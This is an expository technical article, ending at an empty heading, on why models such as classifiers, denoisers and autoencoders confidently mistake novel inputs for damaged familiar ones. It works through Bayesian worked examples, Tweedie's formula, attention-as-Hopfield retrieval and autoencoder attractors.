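# Machine-learning models that mistake new inputs for damaged familiar ones

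## What the failure is and how to recognise it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. When an input is unlike any of them, the model sometimes treats it as a damaged copy of something familiar and confidently gives the answer that would suit the familiar thing. This failure occurs in programs that restore images, sort images or write text.

Suppose engineers train a program on thousands of handwritten digits until it reliably sorts them into ten classes, 0 to 9. Someone then gives it a capital B. The program has no class for letters, and 8 is the digit closest in shape to a B, so it labels the image "8" with a probability of 98%. That would have been a good answer if the image had been a sloppy 8.

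Anyone could run this test with the handwritten letters in *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017). They have the same image format as MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, so existing digit classifiers accept them unchanged. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which a network trained only on MNIST digits received pictures of clothing. The network's uncertainty was higher for a random clothing picture than for a random digit about 97% of the time. It still gave some clothing pictures a digit label with very little uncertainty, though such confident answers were the exception in this test.

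### Basic terms

The training distribution is the range of inputs a model was trained on, together with how often each kind occurred. For the digit program, it consists of digits in the handwriting of particular people, at one size. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from training or very rare in it, such as the letter B. An input can be out-of-distribution even if one of the model's labels fits it. For a model that sorts cats from dogs, Valdenegro-Toro counts a breed missing from the training pictures as out-of-distribution. Researchers also grade novelty by distance from the training distribution. Letters are near the digits and clothing is far from them. Near inputs are harder to detect because they are easier to confuse with familiar ones.

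A corruption is a change, such as noise, blur or a typing error, that obscures the original input without changing what it is, as when a coffee stain covers part of an 8.

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer or, in text, the absence of any stated doubt. A classifier's probabilities add up to 100% over the classes on its list, so 98% for "8" means that 8 fits far better than the other nine digits, not that the image is 98% likely to be a digit. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base much of their argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* on this distinction. Their example is a cat–dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs.

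Four kinds of model come up repeatedly:

- A denoiser takes a corrupted input, such as a grainy photograph, and outputs an estimate of the clean original. Engineers usually train it by adding noise to clean examples and adjusting the model until its output matches what they started from.
- A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its training pushes it to tell the listed classes apart, and nothing in that process requires it to recognise things that are on no list.
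- A reward model gives a score to a response, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers fit it to the preferences of people or of other AI systems, then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs.
- A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far, and writes by choosing one piece after another. Developers train it first on an enormous collection of text and then on examples and feedback that make it useful as an assistant.

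### Three marks

A model has returned to a familiar case when the input is really new, the output would be right for a similar, familiar input, and the model's confidence is no lower than on ordinary inputs.

The second mark needs care with classifiers, because a digit classifier can only output digits, and every digit is the right answer for some image. Reading a B as "8" counts as this failure because a B looks like an 8, but reading it as "7" would just be a mistake. The clothing pictures are therefore a doubtful case. They were new, and some of the answers were confident, but a sandal doesn't look like a badly drawn 5, and Valdenegro-Toro attributes these answers to plain error.

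A cleaner test pairs a familiar item with a copy in which one detail has been changed so that the correct answer changes. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) makes such pairs from pictures, for instance a normal rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears. If a model counts two ears in both pictures, the experimenter knows that its answer for the edited picture fits the normal rabbit.

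For text, the third mark depends on what the model writes. A chatbot that replies "this may be a typing error, so I will assume you meant the usual version" has made the same substitution, but the problem is much smaller because the user knows about it and can object.

### Other responses to novelty

A model can respond to a new input in at least four other ways.

In a return to the average, the output drifts towards a typical or hedged value. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and found that as inputs moved further from the training data, outputs tended to approach the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier of ten equally common digits, that guess is about 10% for each. Varying the input helps distinguish this from a return to a familiar case. A model returning to the average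 gives a strange B and a strange K much the same vague output, whereas one returning to a familiar case confidently labels each as the digit it resembles.

This result is evidence against the view that networks are generally overconfident far from their training data, but it doesn't rule out the failure. Kang and colleagues studied shifts in which the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, such as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches of the same objects. Their experiments therefore provide less evidence about things that belong to no known class. They also report exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. And the average over a dataset can move towards the hedged value while some individual answers stay confident, much as in the clothing example.

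Extrapolation means continuing a learned trend beyond the training data, rightly or wrongly. Valdenegro-Toro uses the word more broadly, for any answer outside the training data, and illustrates it with a model fitted to a sine wave between −π and π. Outside that range, the model's curve continues but diverges from the true wave. The error comes from extending a pattern rather than from any particular familiar input.

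Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else. Kang and colleagues gave some of their classifiers an "abstain" option and trained them to predict a reward of +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If $p$ is the probability that the best answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is $p - 4(1-p)$, which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. A blind guess among ten equally common classes has an expected reward of −3.5, so the best choice without seeing the input is to abstain. A network that returns to the average therefore abstains, which guards against wrong answers.

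In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the mistakes of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, into a systematic part and a random part that has no consistent direction. A model counting the ears of the four-eared rabbit might give three or five if it miscounts at random, but it gives two if it returns to the familiar case. Alzahrani and colleagues found that 77% of the wrong answers on their altered pictures gave the usual count, which is hard to explain as poor counting.

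The list is probably incomplete. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, a short forum post, suggests that models may also blend the behaviours that suit the closest known inputs. When one known input is much closer than the rest, the blend would look just as if the model had treated the new input as that familiar one.

### Why the habit is useful

A program that took every odd input literally would be annoying to use. For example, someone who asks for "the captial of France" wants the capital. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) lists everyday sources of damage, including scanning errors, faulty speech transcription and stray text from copying and pasting.

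People repair language in the same way. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) develops one standard account, in which a listener weighs how likely a slip of the tongue is against how plausible the intended meaning would be. The listener may therefore replace an implausible sentence with a sensible one that differs by a word or two. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested this with sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". People answered questions about implausible sentences correctly 92% of the time, against 95% for plausible ones. When they had to do sums at the same time, the figures fell to 75% and 82%. The human result is suggestive at best, because only 14 people provided usable data, but three of the seven language models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini) also relied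 more on plausibility when they had to do sums.

A model can also repair damaged inputs without being trained to do so. Garg and Beck trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. When they deleted or replaced some of the numbers, the models often still continued the sequence correctly. Before further training on moderately damaged sequences, accuracy fell to half when 40% of positions were damaged. Afterwards, it took 90%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean sequences.

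In all these tests, the correct answer was by design the answer to the undamaged sequence. If someone had included the out-of-place number on purpose, the model would have received the same input and produced the same output, but the output would have been wrong. Whether a repair is correct depends on where the input came from, and it may not be possible to tell that from the input alone.

Even so, developers have good reason to strengthen the habit, because damage is common and models still handle it imperfectly. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put single-character typos into 5% of the words in a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, and from 67% to 51% for the older Llama 3.1 8B.

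### Telling damage from novelty

The difficulty is to repair damaged inputs without also "repairing" new ones. Li and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the correct label the same, such as noise or a switch from photograph to cartoon, from inputs that belong to a class the model has never seen. They argue that handling the first kind well makes it harder to detect anything unusual from the model's outputs. Engineers want a network to give the same output for a clean 8 and a smudged 8, and to the extent that they succeed, the output can't be used to tell that the 8 was smudged.

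Training a model to be less confident can also make it worse at recognising familiar objects in altered pictures. Li and colleagues added unrelated pictures to an image classifier's training data and trained it to give every class equal probability on them. The classifier became better at flagging most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known objects fell by over 10%.

*A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task (2026)* reports a more direct comparison, using a model that knew five classes of small photographs. Standard novelty scores separated new classes from clean pictures of known classes almost perfectly, at 0.94 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the known pictures had altered lighting or colour, the same scores managed only 0.50 to 0.57, so they could detect that an input was unusual but not whether it showed a new kind of object or a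 change in lighting or colour. The paper's own monitor reached 0.99, but it had the true class labels of each batch, with everything new marked "other". People can often make this distinction by looking, which suggests that the images contain the necessary information and the scores fail to capture it.

Some damage also removes the information needed to identify the input. If blur makes a 3 and an 8 indistinguishable, a model is correct to treat the image as a damaged digit, but a confident "8" is still unjustified. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection (2026)* argues for rejecting such inputs, disagreeing with researchers who think a model should cope with every change that leaves the list of classes intact.

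*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty (2018)* considers deliberately translating a new input into a familiar one that calls for the same action, such as the same turn of a car's steering wheel. It warns that some inputs have no meaningful familiar counterpart and that relying on a single best guess could be catastrophic. It therefore proposes keeping a range of possible counterparts, which should be wide when the input is very strange, so that the car drives cautiously. This works only if the range widens, and it stays narrow when the model mistakes a new input for a damaged familiar one.

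### What counts as new for a language model

For the digit program, novelty is easy to define, since anyone can check that the training set contains no letters. It is harder to define for a language model trained on much of the internet. Probably nobody has ever asked for a picnic menu for eleven beekeepers on a disused oil rig, yet a current chatbot will write one without trouble. To count as new, an input must therefore be of a new kind, rather than just an unseen string of words, but there is no agreed list of kinds. Defining new inputs as those to which the model assigns a low probability doesn't help much either, because the model might assign an ordinary probability to an input it mistakes for a familiar one.

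Researchers have tried different ways to make sure that test inputs are new to a model. Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model only on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no typing errors, so any typing error they added would be new to it. This makes for a clean experiment, but the model has no practical use. *OODBench (2026)*, a set of test images for models that read both pictures and text, instead estimates how far its images overlap with training data, and concludes that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of open-source models. Outsiders can't directly repeat this check on a model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

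Even a good check of an input's content would miss some novelty. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the goal, the form of the interaction or some hidden assumption changes.

For these reasons, the first mark is the weakest one for large models. Edited pairs help somewhat. A four-eared rabbit may appear somewhere on the internet, but two-eared rabbits are certainly far more common, and for most purposes that imbalance is enough for the test.

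### One failure or several

Researchers study these errors under several names and mostly in separate literatures. People who work on classifiers call them overconfidence. In image reconstruction, *FB-GDM (2026)* uses "hallucination" for cases such as one in which a method that relied on a model of human faces added facial features to a picture of a cat. *When the Prior Is Wrong (2026)* calls the underlying fault "prior misspecification", where a prior is what a model treats as likely before it processes the current input. Alzahrani and colleagues call the counting errors they study "knowledge bias". In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use "reasoning rigidity" for models that fall back on a well-known solution when the question has changed. Researchers also test for this habit with altered riddles.

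It is a hypothesis that these are all the same failure. Jang and colleagues explicitly distinguish reasoning rigidity from hallucination, by which they mean making up facts. Similar outward signs could also have different causes. In one of their examples, a model took the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typing error and went on to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its written reasoning includes a diagnosis of damage. The digit program that labels a B as an 8 need not make any such diagnosis, since the B may fall on the 8 side of a boundary between digits learned in training. The cases might share a more abstract pattern, in which the model chooses the best of the explanations it knows, however badly that one fits.

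## Why inference over known cases is confident far from them

A machine sends a signal of either 0 volts or 1 volt along a wire, each half the time. The wire adds random noise, so a receiver at the far end has to infer which signal the machine sent from an inexact reading. One day the reading is 10 volts, probably because someone has connected a battery to the wire. Yet if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 volt and the receiver applies Bayes' rule to the two signals it knows, it calculates a probability of about 99.993% that the machine sent 1 volt.

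The arithmetic is correct, but the error comes from assuming that the machine sent one of the two signals and that the noise had its usual size. The same calculation, with images in place of voltages, gives the best possible denoiser for a finite training set.

### The ideal denoiser

Suppose there are $N$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, all equally likely in advance, and the input $y$ is one of them plus Gaussian noise. Such noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate (for an image, every pixel). If the original was $x_i$, the probability density of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, so it falls very quickly with distance. Bayes' rule divides each of these numbers by their total, which gives each example its posterior probability, or weight:

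$$w_i(y) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^N \exp\left(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

This is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Each score here is the negative squared distance divided by twice the noise variance.

The denoiser must turn these weights into one output. Engineers usually train it to minimise squared error. For any output $f$, the expected squared error is the variance of the posterior plus the squared distance from $f$ to the posterior's average. Only the second part depends on $f$, so the best output is the average itself:

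$$D(y) = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i(y)\, x_i$$

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) gives this argument in full. According to *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), the weighted average is the exact optimum of the usual training objective at every noise level if the network is flexible enough to represent it.

Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, $D(y)$ lies in the convex hull of the examples, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For three points in a plane, that is a triangle. The output stays inside this shape however far away the input is, so the ideal denoiser can't continue a trend beyond its training data.

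At low noise, the output becomes a single example. The ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{w_j(y)}{w_i(y)} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|y-x_j\|^2-\|y-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $x_i$ is nearer than $x_j$, the ratio shrinks to zero as $\sigma$ does, and the nearest example ends up with all the weight. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for every input with a single nearest point. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and denoising it repeatedly. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), an arbitrarily large diffusion model, trained as well as possible, would therefore only reproduce its training set.

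### Two readings on the wire

For the two signals, the weight of the 1-volt signal simplifies to

$$w_1(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-0.5)/\sigma^2}}$$

The denoiser's output is the same number, since the other signal is 0. With $\sigma = 1$, a reading of 0.6 gives about 0.525, close to a coin toss, while a reading of 10 gives about 0.99993. The standard deviation of the posterior, which would normally serve as an error bar, is 0.5 volts for the first reading and 0.009 volts for the second. So the receiver reports far more certainty about the reading of 10, even though neither signal would plausibly produce it.

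This confidence comes from the squares in the formula. The reading of 10 is 10 volts from one signal and 9 from the other, and half the difference between 100 and 81 is 9.5, so the odds are $e^{9.5}$, or about 13,000 to 1. Noise of 9 standard deviations practically never happens, but noise of 10 is rarer still, and the formula only compares the two. The prior makes little difference at this distance. Even if the machine sent 1 volt only 1% of the time, the probability of that signal given a reading of 10 would be 99.3%.

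### The evidence that normalisation discards

The receiver did compute a number that could have raised the alarm. The evidence, the probability density of the reading under all known explanations together, is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N p(y \mid x_i)$$

The evidence is about 0.35 for the reading of 0.6 volts and about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ for the reading of 10 volts. But Bayes' rule uses the evidence only as a divisor, to make the posterior probabilities add up to 1. At 10 volts, the two signals contribute about $5.1 \times 10^{-19}$ and $3.8 \times 10^{-23}$ to the evidence. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.99993 and 0.00007, and would give the same result if both were a billion times larger. A receiver that passes on only the posterior therefore discards the low evidence that could indicate a new kind of input. Some practical detectors try to recover this information.

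Another way to write the ideal denoiser has the same gap. Differentiating $p(y)$ multiplies the Gaussian term for each example by $(x_i - y)/\sigma^2$, and dividing by $p(y)$ turns the terms into the weights $w_i$. Therefore

$$\nabla \log p(y) = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i(y)\,\frac{x_i-y}{\sigma^2} = \frac{D(y)-y}{\sigma^2}$$

and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

$$D(y) = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(y)$$

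*Variational Flow Models* (2024) proves Tweedie's formula line by line for any prior. The name comes from Maurice Tweedie, whom the statistician Herbert Robbins credited in 1956, according to *Tweedie Calculus* (2026). That paper describes the effect as moving each observation towards higher density. The correction grows as the input gets further from the known cases. At 10 volts, the slope of $\log p$ is about −9, so the formula subtracts 9 volts and returns 1. It uses the slope of the log density but not its height, so multiplying $p$ by any constant doesn't change the answer.

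Statisticians have argued about how to read such posteriors. *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a blog post, reproduces an exchange in which Dennis Lindley defends them as conditional statements, which give probabilities among the hypotheses suggested so far and allow new ones to be added later. On that reading, 99.993% is correct given the listed hypotheses. A user, or the next program in a chain, makes a mistake by treating it as a probability that also accounts for hypotheses not on the list.

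More data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the machine gets stuck at 0.5 volts and the receiver takes 100 readings, assuming that they all come from one of its two signals. Both explanations are equally wrong. Each reading adds its value minus 0.5 to the log odds. That amount is as likely to be positive as negative, so the total drifts randomly. After 100 readings its typical size is 10, and in about 65% of runs one of the signals has a probability above 99%.

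Biologists have met this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees from genetic sequences. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) showed that when the candidate models are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian selection tends to assign a high probability to one and reject the others. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) explains that if one candidate is closer to the truth than the rest, the probability eventually concentrates on it even though it is wrong.

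### If the model estimates the noise

So far the receiver has known that the noise is 1 volt. Suppose it has to estimate the noise from the reading instead, by choosing the $\sigma$ that makes the reading most probable. Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, differentiates the likelihood, and setting that derivative to zero gives a simple condition. At the best noise level, the average squared distance from the input to the examples, using the posterior weights, equals $d\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With one coordinate and a reading of 10, this means

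$$\sigma^2 = 81\,w_1 + 100\,(1-w_1), \qquad w_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-9.5/\sigma^2}}$$

The solution is $\sigma \approx 9.49$ and $w_1 \approx 0.526$. The receiver now attributes the strange reading to a very noisy wire, on which 9 volts of noise is about as likely as 10. The formula for the weights hasn't changed, but the receiver now fails by outputting roughly 0.5, the average of the two signals. For the reading of 0.6, the noise estimate is 0.49 and the weight is 0.603, so the receiver is now more confident about the ordinary reading than about the strange one.

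Engineers build "blind" denoisers, which are not told the noise level. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) showed in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* that the best possible blind denoiser averages over noise levels, weighting each by its posterior probability. The receiver above instead picks the single most likely level.

The example is too simple to show that blind denoisers avoid this failure. For one thing, it relies on the noise estimate being free to rise, but developers train blind denoisers on a limited range of noise levels. If the receiver's noise estimate could not exceed 2 volts, then at a reading of 10 volts it would estimate the noise at 2 volts and give the 1-volt signal a weight of 0.915.

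The number of coordinates matters even more. Let $a$ be the distance from the input to the nearest example and $b$ the distance to another one that is almost as near. When the nearest example dominates, the noise estimate is about $a/\sqrt{d}$, and putting this into the ratio of weights gives

$$\log \frac{w_a}{w_b} \approx d\,\frac{b-a}{a}$$

With one coordinate and distances of 9 and 10, the odds in favour of the nearer example are only about 1.1 to 1. But a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If one training image is just 1% farther away than another, the odds in favour of the nearer one are more than ten trillion to one, even after the noise estimate has risen to fit the input. An ideal blind denoiser for images can therefore return to a familiar case very confidently. It returns to the average only when the input is so far away that its distances to the examples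 are almost equal in relative terms.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed that having many coordinates helps when inputs really are noisy copies. They simulated data from two clusters that varied in only two directions. When the whole space had two dimensions, the noise estimates were widely scattered and the blind denoiser generated poor samples. In 500 dimensions, the estimates were precise and the samples were good. But if the input is new, such a model's noise estimate also includes the real difference between the input and its nearest example.

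The weight of the 1-volt signal also depends on the shape of the noise, and the table gives it under four assumptions. The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially with distance, whereas that of Gaussian noise falls exponentially with the square of distance. Cauchy noise has much heavier tails, so very large errors are fairly common.

| Assumed noise | Reading 0.6 | Reading 10 | Reading 100 |
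|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.525 | 0.99993 | almost exactly 1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation estimated | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| Laplace, standard deviation 1 | 0.570 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Cauchy, width 1 | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.505 |

Confidence keeps growing with distance only in the first row. It levels off with Laplace noise and eventually fades with Cauchy noise, because under Cauchy noise an error of 100 volts is nearly as likely as one of 99. Confidence grows in a similar way in classifiers built from ReLU units, a common component of neural networks.

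Tweedie's formula also depends on the type of noise. *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian* (2026) derives a version for log-normal noise, which multiplies the signal instead of adding to it. In this version, the estimate starts from the logarithm of the observation, and the slope term grows in proportion to the observation.

We should therefore expect a model to return to a familiar case when it assumes small noise with thin tails, or when it estimates the noise but has many coordinates to compare. A model that assumes heavy tails, or estimates the noise with few coordinates to compare, is more likely to return the average. Kang and colleagues found that trained networks often drift towards the average, which is consistent with the second kind of model but doesn't show that those networks estimate noise in this way.

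### Adding "none of these"

The direct remedy is to give the receiver another explanation, "none of these". Suppose it has a prior probability of 1% and spreads its density evenly over readings from −50 to 50 volts, at 0.01 per volt. Its posterior probability is

$$P(\text{none} \mid y) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99\,p(y)}$$

At a reading of 0.6 volts, the new explanation has a probability of about 0.03%, so it hardly affects ordinary readings. At 10 volts, its probability falls short of 1 by only about five parts in a thousand trillion. It becomes more probable than the known signals at about 4.9 volts, which is 3.9 standard deviations beyond the nearer signal. The evidence now affects the answer because there is something to compare it with. Its value alone had no fixed meaning, since a density depends on the units of measurement.

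The drawback is that someone must choose a density for the unknown. The objection in Barnard's exchange with Lindley is that a hypothesis is useful only if it lets you compute probabilities for the data, and "something else" doesn't do that until someone defines it. The even spread is an arbitrary choice, and it fails badly outside its range. At a reading of 60 volts, "none of these" has a density of zero, so the receiver is once again almost certain that the machine sent 1 volt.

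Widening the range would be an easy fix for a single wire, because spreading the density over −5,000 to 5,000 volts moves the tipping point only from 4.9 to 5.9. For the small colour image, however, doubling the range of every coordinate divides the density by $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. A choice of range that seems to matter little for one pixel can therefore determine whether the model ever classifies an input as new.

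The "none of these" explanation also doesn't help with new inputs that resemble familiar ones. If an engineer adds a third signal at 0.6 volts, the receiver will still read it as a noisy 0 or 1, as the digit program does with a letter B. The two remedies can work against each other. If the receiver estimates the noise and treats the estimate as exact, a known signal with enough noise can account for a reading of 10. The evidence at that reading then rises from $5 \times 10^{-19}$ to about 0.025, and the probability of "none of these" falls to 0.4%.

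### The same average in Hopfield networks and attention

A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores a set of patterns and, when it receives a damaged one, moves step by step towards a stored pattern. Modern versions do this with a softmax, and the resulting step is very close to the ideal denoiser. Expanding the squared distance shows why:

$$-\frac{\|y-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{y \cdot x_i}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

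The last term is the same for every example, so it cancels in the softmax. If all the examples have the same length, the middle term cancels too, which leaves

$$D(y) = \sum_{i=1}^N \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{y \cdot x_i}{\sigma^2}\right) x_i$$

This is also the formula for attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Attention compares a query with a list of keys and returns a weighted average of the values attached to them. Here the query is the damaged input, and the examples are both the keys and the values. The signals 0 and 1 have different magnitudes, but subtracting 0.5 from every voltage turns them into −0.5 and 0.5, which have equal magnitude, and the two formulas then match exactly.

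Smart and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution. They trained a one-layer transformer to recover the clean version of a noisy query, given 500 clean examples. For data on a sphere, it came close to the lowest possible error. For data in clusters, the trained network had the predicted form, but it multiplied the comparisons by about 5.1, while the formula for infinitely tight clusters gives 10. They also showed that one attention step is one downhill step on the energy function of a modern Hopfield network. Repeating the step could make the estimate worse, because the estimate could settle on a point that no longer depended on the query.

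The noise variance in the denoiser corresponds to the temperature of the softmax. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) studies a layer whose stored patterns are blurred copies of hidden originals and whose query is another blurred copy. The output is a mix of all the stored copies at high temperature and the closest copy at low temperature. In between, the layer pools the copies of the correct original and can recover that original, which was never stored. A weighted average of known cases can therefore produce something that matches none of them, though it stays within their convex hull. On two standard sets of small images, however, accuracy was best at temperatures low enough for single examples to dominate.

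Hopfield networks also assume that every query comes from a stored pattern, the same kind of assumption that makes the receiver go wrong. In *Adaptive Hopfield Network*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) define a query as a variant of a stored pattern, and correct retrieval as finding the pattern most likely to have produced it. They point out that the right measure of similarity depends on the kind of change. For example, "click" is close to "tap" in meaning, "clique" in sound and "clock" in spelling. Their network learns a suitable measure from samples, which should help it choose between stored patterns, but their definition doesn't allow for a query that comes from something the network has never stored.

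This connection is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem, because their attention layers compare learned representations of the text in the prompt, rather than whole training examples, and many other operations act on the result. The shared formula shows that a transformer has a component well suited to this kind of retrieval, but it doesn't show how much a trained model uses it that way.

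### How far real networks follow the ideal

Networks only approximate the ideal denoiser, and they differ from it greatly at some noise levels. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the exact ideal denoiser for 1,000 small photographs with a network trained on the same photographs. They added noise to photographs outside that set, used each denoiser to remove it in one step, and counted an output as a copy if it was at least three times closer to one training image than to any other. At low noise, nearly all of the ideal denoiser's outputs were copies, but almost none of the network's were. The network's copying rate peaked at about 26%, at medium noise levels. A network trained on 50,000 photographs produced no copies at any noise level.

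One explanation is that training covers only part of the space. In many dimensions, noise of a given strength has almost the same total size every time, so the noisy versions of a training image lie in a thin shell around it. At low noise the shells are small and separate, and the training objective does not constrain the network's output outside them. At high noise the shells cover nearly everything, but the ideal output, a weighted average of the training images, is then close to their plain average. Copying is most likely at intermediate noise, where the shells still cover many unseen photographs and the ideal weights already favour one training image.

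*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in much larger image generators. Bigger models matched the ideal more closely inside the shells but departed further from it outside them. Inside the shells, for most noise levels, they turned a noisy training image back into the original. The points tested outside the shells were half-finished images that the models had produced while generating, so they reveal little about pictures of unfamiliar things. At low noise, though, an unfamiliar picture also falls outside the shells, where the formula no longer determines what a trained network will do.

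## Denoisers and autoencoders given unfamiliar inputs

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Given training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, engineers adjust the network $f$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \|f(x_i)-x_i\|^2$$

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. Copying the input would score perfectly, so many autoencoders make the task harder with a bottleneck. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. A denoiser is trained to recover the original image from a corrupted copy. Training constrains both networks' outputs only for the training images or noisy versions of them, so their response to anything else is an open question.

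### Feeding the output back in

Researchers can study that response by applying the network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. An image is a fixed point if the network returns it unchanged, so that $f(x) = x$. A fixed point is an attractor if every starting image close enough to it ends up there after enough passes. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting images that end up at that attractor. If the training images are the only attractors, any new image that settles will settle on a training image.

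The test for whether a fixed point is an attractor uses the network's Jacobian at that point, a table of how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks small deviations along particular directions. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value, small deviations die out and the point is an attractor. If any is above 1 in absolute value, some deviations grow and the point is not an attractor.

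With one coordinate, the Jacobian is the slope. If the receiver on the wire, which averages signals of 0 and 1 volt, has noise of only 0.3 volts, the slope of its formula is 2.8 at 0.5 volts but only 0.04 near 1 volt. A reading of 0.6 becomes 0.75 after one pass, then 0.94, then 0.993, and settles at 0.996. With noise of 1 volt, the slope never exceeds 0.25 and the only attractor is 0.5. A reading of 10 becomes 0.99993 on the first pass and 0.62 on the second, and drifts down to 0.5. The formula can therefore produce a value close to a familiar signal or to the average, depending on the noise level and the number of passes.

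### Autoencoders that stored their training images

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, applied this test to overparameterised autoencoders, which have far more adjustable weights than they need to fit their training data. They trained a network with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 small ImageNet photographs until the error was below $10^{-8}$. All 500 photographs became attractors. They then applied the network repeatedly to 40,000 ImageNet test images and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no other attractors.

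This network often recovered a training photograph even when half of the image was corrupted. Sometimes, though, the damaged photograph lay in the wrong basin, and the network restored a different training photograph that looked similar. Its recovery rates were close to those of a program that picks the training image nearest to the input, which is also what the ideal denoiser does at low noise.

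A network can fit its training images exactly without making them attractors. For a simple network trained on one image, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that infinitely many settings of the weights reproduce the image without making it an attractor. The training procedure favours settings that do make it one, but how strongly varies. When they trained one architecture on 100 small black-and-white photographs, it stored between 2 and all 100 of them, depending on the optimisation method and the type of unit. In *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, a theoretical study of very wide two-layer networks, Jiang and Pehlevan (2020) found that attractors can fail to form when the training inputs have small magnitudes, but do form when the magnitudes are large enough to push the units into the flat part of their response.

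The ImageNet result is also an extreme case. Some of the networks trained on 100 photographs had spurious attractors, which are attractors that were not training images. An autoencoder that had stored 2,000 handwritten digits returned unseen digits almost unchanged after one pass, and turned them into training digits only when it was applied repeatedly. Engineers usually run an autoencoder once, so this failure would not have appeared in ordinary use.

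An autoencoder trained on very little data can turn an unfamiliar image into one of its training images in a single pass. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a 14-layer network on 20 digits, and it mapped arbitrary images directly to one of the 20.

Later work suggests that stored training images are only one kind of attractor. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025), Fumero, Moschella and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers and iterated on the codes instead of the images. With codes of up to 16 numbers, the attractors tended to resemble individual training images. With longer codes, the resemblance was weaker and the networks reconstructed new images better. The researchers also computed attractors for the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator,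 starting from pure noise. These attractors look more like general building blocks than stored pictures, because combinations of them approximated photographs, satellite images and tissue scans better than combinations of random patterns did.

### Digit-like outputs from random pixels

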